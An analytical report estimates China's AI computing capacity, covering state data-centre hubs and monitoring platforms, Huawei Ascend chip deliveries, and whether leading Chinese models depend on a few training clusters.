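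On Cunningham's assumptions, 16,000 950DTs could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months, but they would need almost three years to train the frontier model Liang described. With 200,000 950DTs, training that model would take about 80 days, so his figure is workable for a company willing to wait. With 50,000 GB300s, it would take about 33 days.

### Deliveries of the Ascend 950DT

Large-scale training on the 950DT depends on Huawei delivering it in quantity, and reports from autumn 2026 describe fairly small installations. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom launched a cluster with room for 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster began operating in November in Shantou,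 on the southern coast.

If each 950DT chip costs $20,000, the Shantou budget would cover at most 7,500 of them, and fewer after paying for the building and network. The cluster is next to a landing station for undersea cables and processes requests from customers abroad, so its purpose is inference. The Shanghai cluster, even when full, would need nearly three years to train LongCat-2.0.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is about 320,000 950DTs out of 1.5 million Ascend chips. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would take at least 160,000 of the 950DTs, or about half. The estimate depends on how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories can make and Huawei can smuggle in, so it could be much too high or much too low. Huawei has also brought forward the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027*,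 2026). Some buyers may wait for it, and a plan that specifies 950DTs today may end up using a different chip.

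## Deciding whether a cluster lies outside the state network

The disputed loan documents place 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a national computing hub. But the servers' owner is a drone distributor, and nothing suggests that the state decides how they are used. Whether such servers are outside the state network depends on what the network includes.

### Hubs, zones and targets

The national planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and other ministries set out the hub system in a May 2021 plan, partly to stop everyone from rushing to build data centres at once. Each hub is a region. The Yangtze River Delta hub, for example, covers Shanghai and three provinces. The eight hubs contain ten zones where the government wants companies to build. Officials call these zones "clusters", but each can hold many unconnected data centres.

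| Hub | Approved data-centre zones |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Parts of Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing; Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu (around Chengdu); Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The difference between a hub and a zone affects several of the cases below. Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* lists the zones where building was to start in the first four hubs. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, is in the Yangtze River Delta hub but not in any of those zones, and the same is true of Beijing in its own hub.

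Huld explains that the early plans gave AI to the eastern hubs because they are close to users. The western hubs were to handle storage, backup and other work that could wait. Officials now count training as work that can wait. The head of a national standards group told Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, that large-model training "can wait in line", unlike remote surgery. China's state television reported in October 2026 that Chongqing sends data 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang, which is not a hub, to train large models on wind and solar power.

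In December 2023 five government bodies set a target for the hubs to receive more than 60% of all new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* adds that at least 80% of the data centres' electricity was to be green. By March 2026 the hubs held over 80% of China's AI computing capacity, Wang and Wu report. That suggests the government met its location target, though the target covered new computing power of every kind, while the March 2026 figure covers only AI capacity, old and new. If officials count whole hub regions rather than just the approved zones, that figure also includes data centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen that might have been there anyway.

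### Monitoring, listing and scheduling

Several state platforms handle information about computing capacity for different purposes. Monitoring a data centre means collecting figures on its size and workload, listing it means advertising its capacity to customers, and scheduling it means sending it jobs.

The planning agency and the National Data Administration have a monitoring and scheduling platform that is officially still a test. Wang and Wu saw its monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 72% of China's AI computing capacity. By late August it covered 1.45 million PFLOPS at 16 bits, and more than 20 organisations that schedule computing had joined, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

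In H100-equivalents:

1.45 million PFLOPS / 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 = 1.47 million H100s

According to the June figures, monitored capacity was 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 72% of the national total. That implies a total of about 1.9 million PFLOPS, of which about 530,000 were unmonitored. The unmonitored capacity equals about 540,000 H100s, or 27 clusters the size of the one Alibaba reportedly provides to Moonshot, if that cluster uses fast Hopper chips. The real totals may be lower, because some operators may have reported Nvidia's doubled headline speeds.

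Coverage seems to be falling, from about 70% in a July Xinhua article to "over 60%" in a September headline in People's Daily's overseas edition. Rapid building could explain this. Xinhua says capacity grew 2.5-fold in the year to March. At that pace, 1.9 million PFLOPS would become 2.4 million in three months, and coverage of 1.45 million would then be 61%.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology relies on a separate system, the China Computing Power Platform, which also has a marketplace. National Business Daily reported from an industry conference that more than 200 providers offered over 2,000 products there by September 2026.

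The same ministry is building a system of "interconnection nodes", with one national node and others for regions and industries. The first 17 provincial nodes include Guizhou's, which the local branches of three state telecom companies will run with the provincial power grid, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). The official plan for the nodes sets out how a data centre joins:

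1. The provider registers with the node and passes its checks.
2. The node gives the provider's capacity an identifier and files it with the national node.
3. The provider connects its systems to the node through a standard interface.
4. A customer submits a request, and the node searches for suitable capacity and network links.
5. The node collects data on the resulting business and reports it to the national node.

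A node can send jobs only to providers that have registered with it. The ministry's 2025 interconnection plan aims to connect the "public" capacity of China's leading computing companies by 2026 and nearly all public capacity by 2028. The plan doesn't define "public", but the word most naturally means capacity for sale to outside customers. On that reading, the plan would cover Alibaba's cloud but probably not a cluster that DeepSeek keeps for its own models.

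### What private owners have to do

A private company can't build a large data centre in China without dealing with the state. Rules that the planning agency issued in 2023 require an energy review before construction starts on any project that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year. Fire-Flyer 2 uses about 26 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a new data centre for a cluster of that size would need a review.

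Inspections continue after the data centre opens. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reports that the industry ministry has told local authorities to inspect the energy efficiency of all computing facilities in 2026 and 2027, if possible. Shanghai checks whether sites with more than 800 standard racks comply with legal limits on energy use, according to its industry commission's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so 800 racks equal 2 megawatts.

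The grid connection also needs approval. In 2025 Volcano Cloud (Datong), whose name suggests a link to ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had to submit plans for two high-voltage lines and a substation. In *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), the city's environment bureau describes three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each, one of them a spare. The other two could together supply up to roughly 300 megawatts. Datong is in Shanxi, outside all eight hubs.

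Registration is close to compulsory. A notice from Shanghai's industry commission, *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), passes on a national instruction to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks, or 250 kilowatts, but specifies no penalty. A second national survey in 2025 was more demanding. Under Shanghai's notice for it, companies are asked to report the investment, the number of chips and the share made in China for sites in operation, under construction or planned, and are responsible for the accuracy of their answers.

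These duties mostly fall on whoever builds or runs the data centre. A developer that rents servers there may not appear in the records.

The rules on location are looser. Under Inner Mongolia's 2024 policy on the Horinger zone, new data centres with 3,000 or more standard racks (7.5 megawatts) should "in principle" go there. Officials enforce this through informal guidance, and a project elsewhere loses the policy's support. Gansu's 2022 rules use the same threshold for Qingyang and, again in principle, bar local governments from offering land or tax breaks outside that zone. A company that badly wanted another site could presumably build there without the benefits.

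Offering capacity through a state platform is voluntary. Inner Mongolia only encourages companies to connect to the Horinger platform, and pays them 10% of the sales they settle on it, up to 2 million yuan a year. A provider reaches that limit with 20 million yuan of sales, which is the yearly rent of about 160 H800s at 14 yuan per chip-hour, so the reward gives the owner of a 10,000-chip cluster almost no reason to join. Shanghai invited suppliers to volunteer in 2026. Those who join must report their capacity, put it under the platform's scheduling system and generally stay for at least a year.

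### The rule against foreign chips

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters cited two unnamed sources and could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

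If the report is right, the rule gives developers a strong reason to avoid state money. Most of the large training runs for which there is good evidence used Nvidia chips, and a developer that wants more of these chips would have to put them in a building without state funding. The rule would therefore tend to make clusters of new Nvidia chips privately funded, even where local officials would gladly have paid for them.

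Because of the rule, Nvidia chips in a new data centre are weak evidence that the project has no state funding, although the owner may have an exemption or be ignoring the guidance. Chinese chips are not evidence either way, since private companies buy them too.

### Four tests

A claim that a cluster is "outside the state network" could refer to any of the following:

- **Location.** Is the cluster outside the hub regions, or only outside the approved zones?
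- **Ownership.** Does a private company own the servers, whoever owns the building? Their history can be hard to trace. Stan writes that Lingmeixin, the drone distributor in the Qingyang case, bought its servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.
- **State money or approval.** Did the state pay for the cluster or select it as a project? Ordinary permits shouldn't count, because every large data centre needs them.
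- **Listing or scheduling.** Can a state platform sell the capacity or assign jobs to it? Monitoring alone doesn't count, since a monitored cluster can still run only its owner's work.

The table applies them to five cases. "None reported" is weak evidence that a site has no local subsidy or platform listing, because these seldom make the news.

| Case | Location | Owner | State money | State listing or scheduling |
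|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 | Not published | High-Flyer | None reported | None reported |
| B300 servers in Qingyang | Hub city | Lingmeixin | None reported | None reported |
| Alibaba's cluster for Moonshot | Unknown, possibly abroad | Probably Alibaba | None reported | Unknown |
| Zhipu's data centre | Unknown | Unclear; probably leased | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's planned campus | Ulanqab, in a hub region | DeepSeek | A state fund owns a small stake in DeepSeek | None reported |

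Fire-Flyer 2 is the strongest candidate for a cluster outside the state network. High-Flyer paid for it, began building it before the government had approved all the hubs, and decided who could use it. Only its location is in doubt. If it is in Hangzhou, it is in a hub region but probably not in an approved zone.

**The Qingyang servers** are inside the state network by location but apparently outside it by the other tests. If the building is new and its owner took state money, the rule that Reuters described would bar the B300s. Official capacity figures for the city would not reveal them. Xinhua describes one Qingyang project under construction that will provide 108,000 PFLOPS, equal to about 109,000 H100s, and the 32 servers would be about 0.5% of that.

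Alibaba's cluster can't be classified as inside or outside the state network until someone establishes where it is. Even if Alibaba sells capacity through a state platform, the chips Moonshot uses may not be available there, because a cloud company can list some of its machines and reserve others for one customer.

Zhipu's data centre reportedly has only Chinese chips, which would satisfy the rule for state-funded projects. But the US restrictions on Zhipu are enough to explain that choice. The available evidence doesn't identify the site's address or owner, so it doesn't show whether the site is private or state-run.

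### DeepSeek's campus in Ulanqab

DeepSeek's job listings support Bloomberg's anonymously sourced report of a 1-gigawatt campus. The listings, for data-centre staff, mention sites as large as "gigawatt-scale campuses", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026).

According to ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, DeepSeek also intends to rent additional capacity from other companies, and more than a dozen firms reportedly have plans in Ulanqab. So evidence of a large cluster in the city would not be enough to attribute it to DeepSeek.

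TechNode reports that the 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs planned for the campus are for inference, and that DeepSeek currently has no plans to train on them. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, or about 21.5 billion yuan. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip that Cunningham estimates for Huawei's older systems, they would draw about 224 megawatts, less than a quarter of the campus's planned power. DeepSeek could use the remaining power for training chips, but no one has reported such a plan. The first part of the campus is not due until the end of 2027 or early 2028, so no current model can have been trained there.

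Ulanqab's data park is inside the approved zone. The Inner Mongolia government's policy defines the Horinger zone as Horinger New Area near Hohhot and the Jining Big Data Industrial Park. Jining is Ulanqab's central district. Reports on DeepSeek's campus name only the city, which also covers a large rural area, so the campus could be inside or outside the park. It is more likely to be inside, because the province wants data centres above a certain size to go into the zone, and a gigawatt is more than 130 times that size.

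The location could also bring state support. The policy offers a share of guaranteed renewable-energy quotas to AI data centres that cost over 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000 PFLOPS. The 160,000 Ascend chips alone would provide 68,000 to 88,000 PFLOPS, depending on the version. But data centres receive the quotas only once they are running, and the policy expires in June 2027, so DeepSeek would need the government to renew it.

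### State money in DeepSeek

The Chinese state also owns part of DeepSeek. In 2026 the company raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* lists the main investors as Liang himself with 20 billion yuan, Tencent with 10 billion, the battery maker CATL with 5 billion, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, with 1 billion.

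That is at most 2% of the round. If all the investors paid the same price, the fund owns about 1 / (367.5 + 50) = 0.24% of the company. Such a stake gives the fund almost no voting power, though it may come with access to information or special rights that nobody has published.

It isn't known whether this money makes DeepSeek's data centres "state-funded" under the rule on foreign chips. The leaked transcript suggests Liang didn't think so, since he still expected to receive mostly Nvidia chips. If the transcript is accurate, either the rule doesn't apply to a company in which a state fund holds a small stake, or DeepSeek expected officials to overlook it.

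### Visible to Beijing, but not necessarily coordinated

The Chinese government may know a great deal about privately owned clusters. The 2025 survey asked operators how many chips they had, a figure foreign analysts have spent years trying to estimate. In January 2026, according to state television, the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of every province and of "key computing companies" by the end of the year. If those companies include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, officials could soon have regular data on much of the country's private capacity. They would still struggle to count smuggled chips, because companies that own them have good reason not to report them.

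A cluster located in a hub may involve very little coordination. Volcano Engine is building a 100-megawatt data centre at Horinger, and a local planning committee approved the design, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). The approval gave officials a say in the buildings and the substation, but not in which models ByteDance trains there.

The national figures also show that some capacity in the hubs is unmonitored. The hubs held over 80% of AI capacity in March, while the monitoring system covered 72% in June, including some sites outside the hubs. Unless the hubs' share fell sharply between March and June, at least 8% of China's capacity was in a hub but unmonitored. That is equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, more than seven times the reported Alibaba cluster, even if that cluster uses fast Hopper chips.

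Sales of public AI computing appear small by comparison. 李 (2026) reports that use of these services had reached 1.407 billion chip-hours by December 2025. If that is a yearly total, it equals about 160,000 chips running nonstop for a year, and many of them were probably slower than an H100.

The state does schedule computing work, including at some centres outside the hubs. Xinhua visited one in Zhengzhou, in the non-hub province of Henan, that has tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators and is part of the national scheduling system. Its operator says that moving work between centres raised utilisation across its network from under 50% to full load. The Qingyang servers appear to be the opposite case, located in a hub but outside the scheduling system.

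## Counting the clusters that frontier training depends on

A claim that Chinese frontier training depends on a handful of clusters should say what would prove it wrong. Here it has two conditions:

- Five clusters or fewer did the pre-training for at least seven of ten leading Chinese models of 2025 and 2026.
- If those clusters disappeared, the developers could not replace them within six months.

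The thresholds are arbitrary, but they make the claim testable. The claim would fail the first condition if ten models came from ten separate clusters, and the second if China had plenty of spare fast chips.

### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips by how Chinese companies obtained them. The author, Aqib Zakaria, gives these medians and 90% ranges:

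| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows, which cover mainland China, add up to about 1.8 million chips. Zakaria trusts the total only to within an order of magnitude. A single news story about Supermicro executives accused of a $2.6 billion smuggling plot raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

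Epoch AI arrives at a similar figure. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly 1 million. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding them gives 1.3 to 2.6 million on the mainland. Zakaria's estimate is not independent of Epoch AI's, though, because it takes most of its figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

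Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that both convert chips to H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed, and use 16-bit speed only for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. For most Nvidia chips, the result is the same as in a 16-bit comparison, but Huawei's 910B counts as 0.34 of an H100 instead of 0.40.

In a companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's total computing power from the amount of work its AI systems do. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the match is weak evidence. Corvino estimated that the workloads need about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

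Corvino's estimate for training is more useful here. It starts from the H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, adds half for suspected under-reporting, and scales up to some twenty developers with several runs each. The result is 298 million chip-hours a year. Corvino assumes that training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% utilisation:

298 million / 2,336 hours per chip = 128,000 H100-equivalents

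That would be enough for six clusters of 20,000 fast chips or 62 clusters the size of V3's. If the clusters trained all year, 43,000 chips could do the same work. So even if the estimate of the workload is right, it doesn't show whether the clusters are few or many.

### Why the official total is not a count of H100s

China's "intelligent computing capacity" stood at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That equals the combined rated speed of about 2.6 million H100s, at 0.989 PFLOPS each (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). Rated speed is a poor guide to how many H100s the chips could replace.

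Differences in number format are the biggest problem when comparing computing power figures. The industry ministry's figure for the end of 2024 was 90 EFLOPS, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). For the same date, the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur counted 725 EFLOPS, Gu reports. Six months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, gave 788 EFLOPS in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025).

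China can't have built eight times its existing capacity in half a year. CAICT specifies 16-bit numbers, whereas official definitions the Beijing Municipal Government published in 2022 used 32-bit numbers. An A100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, so the change in format probably explains most of the jump. Capacity would appear to have grown 29-fold by September 2026 if measured from the ministry's 2024 figure, but 3.6-fold if measured from IDC's.

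The format also explains a claim in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), which compares China's total for March with its machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The Top500 uses a more demanding format, in which the same capacity would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS instead of 1,882. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the list.

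Two official bodies give different 16-bit totals for June 2026. The industry ministry gave 2,185 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, the Internet Info Agency (2026) reports. The difference is nominally equal to about 217,000 H100s, more than ten times the cluster that Alibaba reportedly provides to Moonshot.

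CGTN (2026) dates the state monitoring platform's 72% coverage to the end of March, but the capacity on the platform in late August was only 60% to 66% of the June totals. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports a ministry announcement in September that monitoring now works nationwide. These reports could both be correct if the platform covers every province but many data centres remain unconnected.

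Even an accurate total would combine chips that can't train a model together. Accelerators from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, so Cunningham concludes that they can't simply form one tightly synchronised cluster. The total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and probably most smuggled ones.

CCTV News gives a national "rack utilization rate" of 71.4%. The Beijing government defines this rate as the number of racks in use divided by the total, so a rack full of idle accelerators would count as used.

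The most relevant official figure is that China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each in June 2026. Xinhua gives the same number for September, although national capacity had grown by 407 EFLOPS since June, equal on paper to about 410,000 H100s. Either the new chips went into existing sites and small ones, or nobody had updated the count. A facility can also hold several unconnected clusters, or a single cluster of slow chips.

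### What the large platforms own

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu probably have the largest fleets of AI chips in China, but Epoch AI's data doesn't show how large. Epoch AI combines all Chinese customers into one category in its figures on chip owners and has left a breakdown by company for later. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates what individual developers can use, initially covered only American companies.

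CAICT cites an estimate that internet companies account for 53% of the use of AI computing in China. Applying that share to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents on the mainland gives about 960,000 for the whole industry, or a rough ceiling of 240,000 on the average for the four companies. The true average is probably lower, because Meituan and other internet companies also use some of that computing. The share may also refer to spending instead of chips, and it counts the industries that use the computing, so Alibaba's servers may appear under the industries of its cloud customers.

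The evidence on individual companies covers only parts of their fleets:

| Company | Part of the fleet | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 100-megawatt data centre at Horinger | Up to 68,000 | Assumes that H100-class servers use all the power |
| ByteDance and Tencent | H200s imported in 2026 | About 10,000 each | The report gives a typical figure for large internet companies |
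| Alibaba | 470,000 chips from its subsidiary T-Head | 70,500 | Counts all sales, including any to outsiders |
| Alibaba | 20,000 Hoppers for Moonshot | 3,000–20,000 | Type of chip |
| Baidu | 200,000 chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin | 25,800 | Counts all sales, including any to outsiders |

The T-Head and Kunlunxin figures are ChinaTalk's estimates. The Horinger figure uses Epoch AI's calculation that an H100 or H200 needs 1,472 watts, including the rest of the server and the network. Adding these figures together doesn't give a company's total fleet, because they leave out most of its older Nvidia chips.

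In 2024 Chinese companies stockpiled over 1 million H20s worth $16 billion, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in TechIntelPro's *Omdia China hyperscalers push AI innovation despite GPU limits*. Those chips amount to only about 150,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent used their H20s mainly for their own projects instead of renting them out. In the leaked DeepSeek transcript, the founder also says Huawei sold "bigger internet companies" more than the 16,000 Ascend 950s it allocated to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk thinks these companies were probably ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

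Analysts can also estimate chip counts from the capital spending in company filings, but they have to guess how much of it went to accelerators. Epoch AI had the same problem with the American platforms, whose accounts don't separate AI chips from buildings and other equipment. It estimated that Nvidia's share of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta reached about 30% in 2024. If a Chinese platform spent 100 billion yuan in a year and put 30% of it into Nvidia servers, at $27,000 per chip, it would get about 154,000 chips. At 15%, it would get half as many. Epoch AI could check its American estimates against Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, but those statements don't cover Chinese buyers.

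### Ten models and their clusters

The table covers pre-training only. A dash marks a fact without usable evidence. The fact may be secret, or nobody may have collected it. "Disclosed" means that the developer published the fact, "reported" that someone else did, and "inferred" that it follows from other evidence. Although DeepSeek finished V3 at the end of 2024, the table includes the model because R1 is built on it.

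| Model | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Chip | Cluster size | Owner | Site | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 | H800 | 2,048 | DeepSeek | – | Disclosed |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | – | About 10,000 | Alibaba | – | Reported |
| MiniMax-M1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | H800 | – | – | – | Disclosed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9, on top of K2 | H800 | – | – | – | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 | Nvidia, type disputed | – | DeepSeek | Inner Mongolia | Compute disclosed; chip and owner inferred; site reported |
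| LongCat-2.0 | 10 | Chinese, probably Ascend | 50,000 | – | – | Use of Chinese chips disclosed; size reported |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | Nvidia | Up to 20,000 | Alibaba | – | Compute inferred; rest reported |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.2 | – | – | – | – | Inferred |
| Doubao | – | Mainly Nvidia | – | – | Partly Southeast Asia | Chip inferred; site reported |

The Qwen3 row is new. CAICT says that Alibaba pre-trained the model on 36 trillion tokens with a cluster of the 10,000-GPU class on its own cloud. The model's full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gives its active parameters as 22 billion:

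6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That would take 22 days on 10,000 H800s at 25% utilisation, so the reported size is more than sufficient. CAICT doesn't name the type of GPU. MiniMax has disclosed a cluster for M1's reinforcement learning but not for the pre-training of its underlying model. Doubao's entry is based on Epoch AI's statement that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

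Of the 40 cells in the chip, size, owner and site columns, 23 are blank. The only owners listed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, account for four of the ten models. If each of the other six models was trained on a different owner's machines, there would be eight owners in all. The site column has the fewest entries, with two. Neither is an address, and one relies on a single anonymous official.

**The blanks leave the first condition undecided.** In the most concentrated case, a single Alibaba cluster could have trained Qwen3, M1 and all three Kimi models. Five clusters would then cover nine of the ten models, enough to meet the condition. In the most dispersed case, each model had its own cluster, so five clusters would cover only five models, which is too few. K2 and K2.5 could plausibly have shared a cluster, because both ran on H800s in similar servers. If they were the only models to do so, five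 clusters would cover six models, one short of the threshold. One more shared cluster would be enough, for example if Alibaba had used the same machines for Qwen3 and K3.

Three of the eight training runs with compute estimates, K3, LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro, account for 71% of the combined 59 × 10^24 FLOP. This concentration partly reflects how fast training runs have grown. K3's share depends on an assumed number of training tokens.

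### Could developers replace the clusters?

The clusters behind V3, Qwen3, V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 and K3 together equal about 62,000 H100s at the upper end of the estimates. This total counts the Qwen3 and Moonshot clusters as fast Hoppers, LongCat's 50,000 chips as 20,000 H100s and V4-Pro's cluster as at most 10,000. It is about 3% of Zakaria's estimate for the mainland. On paper, China added more than six times the clusters' combined capacity between June and September 2026.

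The remaining chips would replace the lost clusters only if enough of them were fast, of the same type and connected by one good network. CAICT thinks a large base model needs a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, and China has only 52 facilities of that size, counting chips of any type. If most of those run inference or serve a telecom company's customers, very few would be available for a leading developer.

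DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so a frontier run doesn't always need 10,000 chips. Zakaria estimates that China legally bought about 116,000 H800s before sales ended in October 2023, enough for about 57 clusters of that size. Some of those chips will have failed since then, and others are scattered among many owners. Even so, a training run like V3's or K2's doesn't depend on one irreplaceable cluster.

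The scarcity of Nvidia chips is a stronger argument for dependence. Nvidia has stopped shipping Hoppers to China, and H20s, which are poor at training, make up nearly half of the computing power that Chinese companies bought legally from foreign makers. A developer that lost a cluster of 20,000 fast Hoppers couldn't order another from Nvidia. It would have to divert chips from inference or other training projects, or find another owner willing to divert theirs.

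A large platform could probably do that within months. Epoch AI estimates that the American cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. CoreWeave had buildings with power ready, bought new machines and could get help from Nvidia. A Chinese owner moving old servers between sites would be slower, but six months is long compared with CoreWeave's times. The users who lost those chips would get slower or more limited service.

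**Local state-backed centres** could help less than their combined capacity suggests. CAICT writes that workloads vary widely across China's AI computing centres, and that those built by local governments or state investment companies in particular need to become more useful. It doesn't say how many of their chips are idle. Many of these centres are also too small for frontier pre-training. A platform in Wuxi schedules work across 20 centres with a combined 3,555 PFLOPS, equivalent to an average of about 180 H100s each. A centre in Wuhan that serves over 400 companies has 400 PFLOPS. China Mobile's pool in Shandong has 1,024 chips of two different models from the same maker.

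Other centres are busy or large. Ningbo reports that its centre's chips are more than 80% used. China Mobile's cluster in Harbin has 6.93 EFLOPS. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, the cluster's rated speed equals that of about 7,000 H100s, and at V3's utilisation it could repeat V3's pre-training in about 16 days. China Mobile and China Telecom have trained their own large models on Chinese chips, so state-owned clusters can do pre-training. But none of the ten models in the table is known to have been trained on one, and a developer that uses Nvidia's software would first have to adapt its code.

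The rental market makes it easier to replace a cluster, but it also concentrates control. Epoch AI found that Chinese start-ups rent from domestic clouds such as Alibaba's and ByteDance's, and Moonshot has advertised for someone to procure cloud computing. A tenant that loses one supplier can approach another, but few suppliers have thousands of fast chips to spare. Alibaba trains its own Qwen models. It also reportedly provides 20,000 Hopper chips to Moonshot, and it received about a third of MiniMax's spending on computing in the first nine months of 2025. If Alibaba kept its chips for itself, it could set back both Moonshot and MiniMax.

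**Splitting a run across sites** would reduce the need for a single large cluster. CAICT describes a test in which China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres with at least 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile trained a 70-billion-parameter model across data centres at over 98%. These results are encouraging for developers with several medium-sized sites, but nobody has shown that training would stay this efficient over ordinary network links or for a model of K3's size. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and K3's take up 40 times as much.

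Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a million H100-equivalents abroad, which would be by far their largest reserve, but doubts that they can use it for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data between countries. This objection is weak if the whole cluster is in one place, since the chips then exchange their gradients locally and the developer in China only sends data and instructions. The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, is a much bigger obstacle. Capacity abroad was a good argument against dependence until the rule took effect, but it no longer is, at least for clusters large enough to fall under the rule.

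That leaves **clusters of Chinese chips**. LongCat-2.0 probably shows that 50,000 Chinese chips can pre-train a very large model. CAICT describes a 10,000-chip-class cluster of Baidu's own Kunlun P800s that can train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at once. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of K3's would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days or 81,000 for 30 days. The smaller number is less than a tenth of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Cunningham thinks a whole K3-scale programme, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. A developer would also have to design its model around Huawei's hardware, as Meituan seems to have done, which could take more than six months.

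So the second condition probably fails for runs the size of V3 or K2, because China has enough fast chips to replace those clusters several times over. It may hold for runs the size of K3, because perhaps only the largest platforms could find enough chips in time. Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to depend on a handful of clusters except to train the largest models, and even that dependence is unproven. There is better evidence that smaller developers depend on a few companies with large fleets of chips, above all Alibaba.

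### Which clusters the evidence misses

Secrecy could make the number of clusters look smaller than it is. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 its database of AI clusters covered 10% to 20% of the world's total by computing power, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, such as the H800 and H20. It calls its coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor".

It also estimates its coverage of all Chinese AI computing at 10% to 20%, based on IDC's total. The two figures are compatible only if most of the Chinese capacity in the database comes from other chips. That would happen if state-backed centres and makers of Chinese chips announced their projects while private owners of Nvidia chips did not. The database would then cover the clusters most likely to have trained the leading models least completely.

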